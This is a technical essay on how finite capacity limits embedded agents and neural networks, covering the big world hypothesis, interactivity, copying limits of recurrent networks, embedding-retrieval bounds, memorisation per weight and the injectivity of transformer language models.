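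For instance, the prior behind AIXI weighs all computable predictors, but no computer can calculate it. The logical induction algorithm competes with traders that run in polynomial time, but needs more than polynomial time itself. Nostalgebraist argues that every good idea an agent can use, such as averaging several models or preferring simple ones, is already part of some strategy in S. R adds only the benefit of doing these things on a scale no agent can manage. An embedded agent is a single member of S, so it doesn't follow R even approximately. A strong chess player may often make the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weighs their advice by their results, but isn't carrying out that procedure.

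One commenter on MIRI's essay argued that general theories are useful even if nobody can apply them directly. Engineers often start with an ideal solution and add assumptions until they can compute it. If the result fails, those assumptions are the first place to look for the error.

Another reply used the example of *minimax search*, which finds the best chess move by examining every possible continuation. No computer can complete the search, but a program that looks a few moves ahead and then applies a simple rule to judge the position plays quite well. A shortened version of an ideal method can therefore work well even when the ideal itself is impractical.

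Nostalgebraist answered that the same ideal can have many shortened versions, some good and some bad, and that we can't tell which are good from the ideal alone. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − ... and 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + ... both add up to π, but after ten terms the first gives 3.04 and the second 3.142. Both are shortened calculations of π, so that fact can't explain why the second is more accurate.

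MIRI's essay anticipates part of this dispute. It compares its position to that of a theorist whose abstract model is meant to explain something that also matters in practical systems, not to be run. But it grants that embedded agents face different kinds of problems from those AIXI solves.

The criticism is weaker when the evaluator is larger than the agent. The designer of Hellman and Cover's five-state machine could work out the best rule for telling the two coins apart, even though the machine itself could not. The criticism is strongest when an agent has no designer to consult, or when its designers are also too small to survey its world.

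### The big world hypothesis

According to the *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn a fixed solution that works well everywhere. Researchers on continual learning therefore conclude that the agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution to its present circumstances, which they call *tracking*.

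Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for a thousand tosses, then 10% of the time for the next thousand, and so on. A predictor that always gives the same answer is right half the time. A predictor with one bit of memory can store the latest toss and predict the same again, which is right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, except on the first toss after each switch. One with enough memory to count the tosses could reach 90%. The one-bit predictor can't represent the whole cycle, but it does much better than any fixed guess because it updates after each toss.

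Experimenters usually create a big world by limiting the agent's resources, such as storage, computing time or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits arbitrary and hard to enforce, and want a setting that limits any agent, however large it becomes. They therefore place the agent in a *universal-local environment*. It is universal because its rule of change can simulate any algorithm, and local because each small part changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts.

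The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The state of a ten-by-ten patch ten steps from now therefore depends on the current state of a 30-by-30 area, and 800 of those 900 cells lie outside the patch. The further ahead an agent in the patch tries to predict, the more information about outside cells it needs, until it needs more than the patch can hold.

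Lewandowski and colleagues' Proposition 3 is the limit described earlier, that some input-output sequences are out of reach for any finite automaton. Because the agent is embedded in its environment, enlarging it can never make it as large as that environment. They mention two further restrictions. An automaton built from cells has a minimum size, so it can't read or change arbitrarily fine details of its world. The environment may also need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton, in which case the automaton is slower than the events around it.

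### Interactivity and the claim that learning must not stop

None of this shows that the agent should keep learning. A thermostat in a big world may need only two states, and nothing is gained by changing them. To obtain the stronger conclusion, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a new objective called *interactivity*. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y, then

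interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour includes both inputs and outputs, over a chosen number of future steps. If the next 1,000 bits of an agent's behaviour are all zeros, both terms are small, so their difference, the interactivity, is close to zero. If the bits are coin tosses, both terms are about 1,000 and the difference is again close to zero. Interactivity is high only when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past.

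Lewandowski and colleagues propose the "interactivity thesis" that this quantity measures the ability to keep adapting. They describe the thesis as speculative and philosophical. One reason to doubt it is a device that works like a music box, storing 1,000 random bits and playing them over and over. The first term is about 1,000 bits, but the second is only a few bits because the past contains the whole sequence. The device's interactivity is therefore almost as high as its memory allows, although it never adapts to anything.

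The paper's first theorem is that an agent's capacity sets upper and lower limits on its maximum interactivity, so a larger agent can always achieve more interactivity. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generates the behaviour by itself. But if the surroundings repeat a random pattern of a million bits, a single-state device that copies its input would have an interactivity of about a million. The upper limit is therefore convincing for an agent that observes only its own outputs, but in general it has to allow for complexity from the surroundings.

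No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, so the measure used in practice relies on the errors of a predictor inside the agent. It compares the errors of a frozen copy of the predictor with those of a copy that keeps learning. Suppose the frozen copy has squared errors of 4, 4 and 4 over the next three steps, and the learning copy has 4, 1 and 0. The interactivity is the difference between the totals, 12 − 5 = 7. To score well, the agent must keep doing things that it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict.

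Their second theorem states that an agent seeking this quantity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, the second part follows from the definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is zero. According to the proof, the agent's policy also has to keep changing, because the actions of a fixed policy become predictable and the predictor could then settle on a fixed answer.

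The conclusion that an agent must keep learning therefore depends on its objective. An agent that seeks interactivity must keep learning even in a small world, because it is rewarded for what its learning achieves. An agent that wants a warm room can stop learning once it finds a setting that works, however big the world is. The one-bit predictor did benefit from tracking under an ordinary objective, but because its coin kept changing.

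The definition of learning also matters. In the sense that Abel and colleagues define, every bounded agent's behaviour eventually converges, because the number of states it needs never rises and cannot fall forever. Even an agent that seeks interactivity converges in this sense. It may keep changing its parameters forever, but it only moves among the same finite set of states.

### Linear and nonlinear networks

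Lewandowski and colleagues turned interactivity into a test with no outside world. The agent's only observation is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses the next action, and a simple linear predictor estimates the actions to come. At each step, the agent simulates its next ten actions, compares how the frozen and learning copies of the predictor perform on them, and adjusts the network to increase the difference. It then acts and updates the predictor.

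The experiments compared *deep linear networks*, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, with *ReLU networks*, the usual nonlinear kind, in which negative values between layers become zero. The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, whereas the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear networks' actions resembled a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor can follow a short piece of such a wave, but only a predictor that keeps changing can follow all of it. The ReLU networks' actions had no predictable structure.

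A shortage of states does not explain this difference, because networks of the same width and depth store the same number of connection weights, whether they are linear or not. The ReLU network can also compute many functions that the linear one can't, since several linear layers in a row compute only what a single linear layer could. Making the linear networks deeper still increased their interactivity considerably, while making them wider helped only slightly. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that extra depth lets the network change its linear function faster. The benefit thus came from faster learning, not from being able to represent more functions.

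The test may also favour linear networks. The predictor is linear, and so is the sequence of actions that a linear network produces, apart from a step that keeps the actions within a fixed range. The predictor is therefore well suited to a linear network's future actions but not to a ReLU network's. A nonlinear predictor might give a different result, though Lewandowski and colleagues chose a linear one because it learns more stably.

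They also acknowledge that, although the networks had at most four layers, calculating the adjustments over ten imagined steps made them behave like 40-layer networks, which are harder to train. The resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. They add that the usual ways of tuning a network's settings may be unsuitable for an agent that never stops learning, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

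## Experiments on capacity limits in trained neural networks

A trained neural network may fail a memory task because it has too few states, which is the counting limit. Even with enough states, it may fail because the way its design maps states to answers rules out some answers (a geometric limit), or because training didn't find weights that work. We can't tell from a low score alone which of these happened.

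The experiments below cover copying, search, storage and telling prompts apart, all with text that exists independently of the network. None tests a system that models a world containing itself. The interactivity experiments came closer, since the agent observed only its own actions, but they measured how much a predictor gained by continuing to learn, not how completely an agent can represent itself.

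### Copying with a fixed memory

Suppose a network reads a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols and then has to write it out from memory. If it has M bits of memory, it has at most 2ᴹ states for Dᴸ equally likely strings. By the S/P limit from the counting proof, the probability of a perfect copy is at most

2ᴹ / Dᴸ

A string of 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet contains about 1,410 bits. A network with 1,400 bits of memory is only about ten bits short, but it can copy at most about one in 1,100 such strings.

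The network's weights don't count towards M, because they are the same whichever string the network reads. A network with billions of weights has the same limit as a tiny network if their working memories are the same size.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this bound in *Repeat After Me* for recurrent networks and other designs that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. They compared these designs with transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps a separate entry for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) it reads, so its memory grows with the length of the string. It looks up earlier entries using a mechanism called attention.

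A transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the original, then writing the symbol that comes next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this. The method can fail only if the same short sequence occurs twice in the original. In a random string of length L drawn from D possible symbols, the probability that some sequence of n symbols repeats is less than L²/Dⁿ, which is under 1% for 300 letters and sequences of five.

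They then trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, with about 160 million weights each, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, with about 40 million. The transformers learned to copy random strings of up to 300 letters using about a hundredth of the examples that the best recurrent network needed. The LSTM did not learn the task.

Another test used training strings of up to 50 letters and test strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent networks' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training, while one version of the transformer stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

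That collapse happened because training on short strings had not given Mamba a method that worked on longer ones. The counting limit doesn't explain it, since Mamba could learn to copy 300 letters when its training included strings of that length, so its memory had room for 60 or 100.

The same is true of the larger models that Jelassi and colleagues tested after ordinary training on text. Given a phone book with at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Allowing 40 bits for each name and about 33 for each ten-digit number, 70 entries take about 5,100 bits, whereas a state of just 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the large recurrent models had enough bits to store the text they failed to copy, and attribute the difference to the transformer's design, which makes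 copying easier.

The recurrent models did better when they could discard most of their input. In one task, the model had to find a short sequence in a string and output what came next. When the string came first, the model had to store all of it, and the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence to find came first, the model could merge all histories that differed only in irrelevant symbols, and the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly.

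These scores are for designs available in early 2024, but the bound holds for any later network with a fixed-size state. Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids that add attention to a recurrent network. The bound does not apply to a hybrid whose attention can reach the entire string. If the attention reaches only the latest thousand tokens, total memory is still fixed, and the bound applies to the recurrent state and those thousand entries together.

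### Search with vectors of fixed length

Many search systems turn each document into an *embedding*, a vector of d numbers. They turn each query into a vector of the same length, then score each document by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. They return the documents with the highest scores.

Suppose there are 46 documents and every pair of them is the correct result for some query. There are 1,035 pairs, so 11 bits are enough to name one, and a single 16-bit number is more than enough. But if each vector has only one number, the system can rank the documents in just one order or its reverse, so it can return only two different pairs. If each vector has two numbers and length one, the documents lie on a circle and every query returns two neighbours, so the system can return at most 46 different pairs. The limit comes from the scoring rule, since the query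 has enough possible values to name every pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied how many dimensions a search system's vectors need. The first version of their paper used the *sign rank* of the table that records which documents are relevant to which queries. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which vectors can give every relevant document a positive score and every other document a negative one, for every query. A search system needs either that many dimensions or one fewer.

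This argument turned out to give a weak limit. A construction that Alon, Frankl and Rödl published in 1985 keeps the sign rank small however many documents there are. For pairs, we can give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To return documents a and b, we want the scores

−(t − a)²(t − b)²

which are zero for a and b and negative for all the others. Multiplying this out gives a constant plus multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴. The constant is the same for every document, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged, and the four multiples are the query vector. Four numbers are therefore enough to return any pair from any number of documents, and 2k numbers are enough for any set of k.

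The drawback is that the scores can be extremely close together relative to their range. If the correct documents are numbers 3 and 7 out of 46, they score 0, the next best scores −9 and document 46 scores about −2.8 million. The gap between the correct documents and the next best is about three millionths of the range, and it shrinks as documents are added, so the construction requires unlimited precision.

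Weller and colleagues therefore replaced the argument with one that requires a minimum gap of 2γ between the scores of correct and incorrect documents, with all vectors of length one. If every set of k documents out of n is the result of some query, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. To see why, take queries for two different sets. Each set contains a document that the other lacks, and moving from one query to the other must reverse the order of those two documents by a clear margin. The query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in d dimensions. This is a counting limit with distinguishable queries in place of states, much as noise limited the number of usable voltage levels.

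Weller and colleagues describe a gap of 0.2 as roughly standard. At that gap, a search engine with a million documents needs at least 425 numbers per vector to be able to return every possible set of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. Most embeddings for web search have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. But a search engine does not need to return every possible set, because most sets of 1,000 documents do not answer any question that someone would ask.

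To test what is achievable in practice, researchers left out language and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. The limit was about 14 documents with five numbers per vector, 47 with 12 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to these results predicts a limit of about 250 million documents with 4,096 numbers, but this extrapolates to vectors 91 times longer than any tested.

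The optimiser's failure at about 14 documents may reflect its method, so Weller and colleagues' conclusion that no real embedding model can do better doesn't follow. With unlimited precision, unit-length vectors of five numbers are enough for any number of documents, and even the theorem with a gap of 0.2 rules out only 569 documents or more. Weller and colleagues mention concurrent work by Bangachev and colleagues that needed fewer dimensions with a different training objective and no required gap. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025), which applies the 1985 construction to databases of linked facts, also raises the question of whether training can find such solutions efficiently.

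### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also tested real search models on a dataset called LIMIT. Each document lists things that one person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, with exactly two correct people per query. The correct people all come from a group of 46, so the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The full version adds documents for almost 50,000 other people.

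| System | Correct documents in the top 2 (46 documents) | Correct documents in the top 100 (50,000 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 numbers | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 numbers | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| GritLM, 4,096 numbers | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 numbers | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| ModernColBERT, many vectors per document | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25, keyword matching | 97.8% | 93.6% |

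These scores are from 2025, and later models may do better. The optimiser showed that the small version needs only about twelve numbers per vector, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why models with thousands of numbers per vector did so badly. A shortage of bits can't explain it either. Each person likes fewer than 50 of 1,850 possible things, so a complete record of one person's likes takes less than 330 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536.

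A further experiment indicates that the models fail because of what they learn. Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model on LIMIT's own test questions, and it placed 98.4% of the correct documents in the top ten with only 32 numbers per vector. When they trained it on similar questions about other things people might like, the best version reached only 2.8%, even with 1,024 numbers per vector. The vectors had room for the answers, but the model had not learned to encode likes in a way that worked for ones it hadn't seen in training.

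Systems that don't reduce each document to one vector avoid the geometric limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. BM25 effectively has a separate dimension for every word, which suits LIMIT because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by nearly 90%.

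### Storing data in the weights

Copying and search tasks test what a network can do with new text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data a network can store in its weights. A network with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) settings, so it can't store more than 16 bits per weight.

It is hard to tell whether a network has stored an ordinary sentence or can predict it from its knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 704. If a trained network gives a string probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a compression program that uses the network's predictions can encode the string in 100 bits. The network must have stored the other 604 bits, because general knowledge doesn't help predict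 a random string.

Researchers trained transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on datasets of increasing size and added up the bits each network stored. The total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, enough to store about 35,700 complete strings of 704 bits each. If it spread that capacity over a million strings, it would store an average of 25 bits of each.

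Maximum storage averaged 3.51 bits per weight for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision doubled the counting limit but increased the measured storage by only 9%. The plateau is therefore well below the counting limit and reflects what this design can store after this kind of training. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights. Their two largest datasets gave lower totals than the others, and they expect further training would have raised those totals.

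Other measurements of storage per weight differ considerably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.78 bits per weight. In all these cases, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but no single figure fits every network and task.

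*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows that a training failure can easily look like a lack of capacity. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. On one model, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per weight and possibly had room for more. On several others, it scored zero on the largest dataset. One of those models initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string that contained only 704. Training reduced this to about 840, but the score was still zero because the measure counts only strings that the model can encode in fewer than 704 bits.

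Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary text, where a network can save space by learning general patterns. As the information in the training data approached the network's capacity, its predictions for new text got worse. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly. This rise and fall in error is called *double descent*. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a network without room for every example has to share information between examples, which makes it generalise.

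According to this theory, merging possibilities helps the network because the features similar sentences share are more useful for new text than the details that distinguish them. The timing of the improvement fits the theory, but larger datasets also provide more evidence of general patterns, so the experiment doesn't prove that a lack of space caused it. With a large enough training set, the networks were no more likely to complete passages they had seen than passages they hadn't.

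### Can a language model tell every prompt apart?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models almost always give different internal states to different prompts, which seems to contradict the pigeonhole limit. The internal state here is the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token of the prompt and uses to predict the next token. A rule is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output.

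The theorem assumes that weights and states are real numbers with unlimited precision. For any two prompts, the difference between their final states is then a type of smooth function of the weights called *real-analytic*. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen weights have probability zero of falling in that set. For example, suppose a toy model with one weight w gives one prompt the state w and another the state w². These states are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a random real number between 0 and 2 will almost certainly be neither.

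Nikolaou and colleagues show that for any two prompts, some weights give different states, so the difference between the states can't be zero for all weights. The model accepts a limited number of tokens, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and the weights that cause at least one collision therefore also form a set of measure zero. Finally, they show that if the initial weights are chosen randomly, training by gradient descent has probability zero of moving them into that set.

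They also searched for collisions in six models and found none. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared about 5 billion pairs of final states. In another test, they chose the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model.

Collisions must nevertheless exist in real computers. If the final state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000ᴸ prompts of length L, so each token contributes about 15.6 bits. Prompts therefore outnumber states once they are longer than about 65,536/15.6, or 4,200, tokens. At 5,000 tokens there are about 2^78,048 prompts, so at least 2^12,512 of them must share a state. Using 32-bit numbers would only double the threshold, to about 8,400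 tokens.

We would expect the searches to find no collisions whether or not collisions exist. If the prompts of 5,000 tokens were spread evenly over the states, two random prompts would share a state with a probability of about 2^−65,536, and 343 billion is only about 2^38.

The theorem doesn't rule them out either. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that finite-precision weights form a finite grid, and that the proof that training preserves injectivity doesn't apply to them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem to a model's output probabilities, also notes that actual models don't use real numbers.

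Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding as one way to create collisions, but they found none when they rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. The final state can still take a huge number of values when the weights are rounded. Von Strauss rounded the states instead, using 100,000 texts, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits.

Those 4-bit collisions occurred because rounding moved nearby states to the same point. The pigeonhole principle didn't force them, because 17 bits are enough to give each of 100,000 texts its own state. Von Strauss proves that rounding to multiples of δ can't cause a collision if δ is less than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two states and d is the number of values in each state. Nikolaou and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0.62 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where each state has 4,096 values. Any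 δ below about 0.0097 would therefore avoid collisions among the prompts they tested.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from a model's internal states. It reconstructed all 100 of the 20-token prompts from the small version of GPT-2 without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each. However, it used the state at every token, not only the last. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one gives the right state, then does the same for the second, and so on. Each state has to identify only one more token, which takes about 16 bits, and the number of states grows with the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

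Whether a language model loses information therefore depends on which prompts we include. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes invertibility for arbitrary inputs, which transformers lack, from invertibility for a restricted set. A model could have a different final state for every prompt that anyone will ever type, and still give most strings of 5,000 random tokens a final state that they share with other strings.

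A collision in the final state matters less to a transformer than to a recurrent network. Two prompts with the same final state lead to the same probabilities for the next token, but the transformer still has separate entries for all the earlier tokens, so its predictions may differ again one token later. A recurrent network has no such entries, so once two prompts have left it in the same state, the difference between them is permanently lost.
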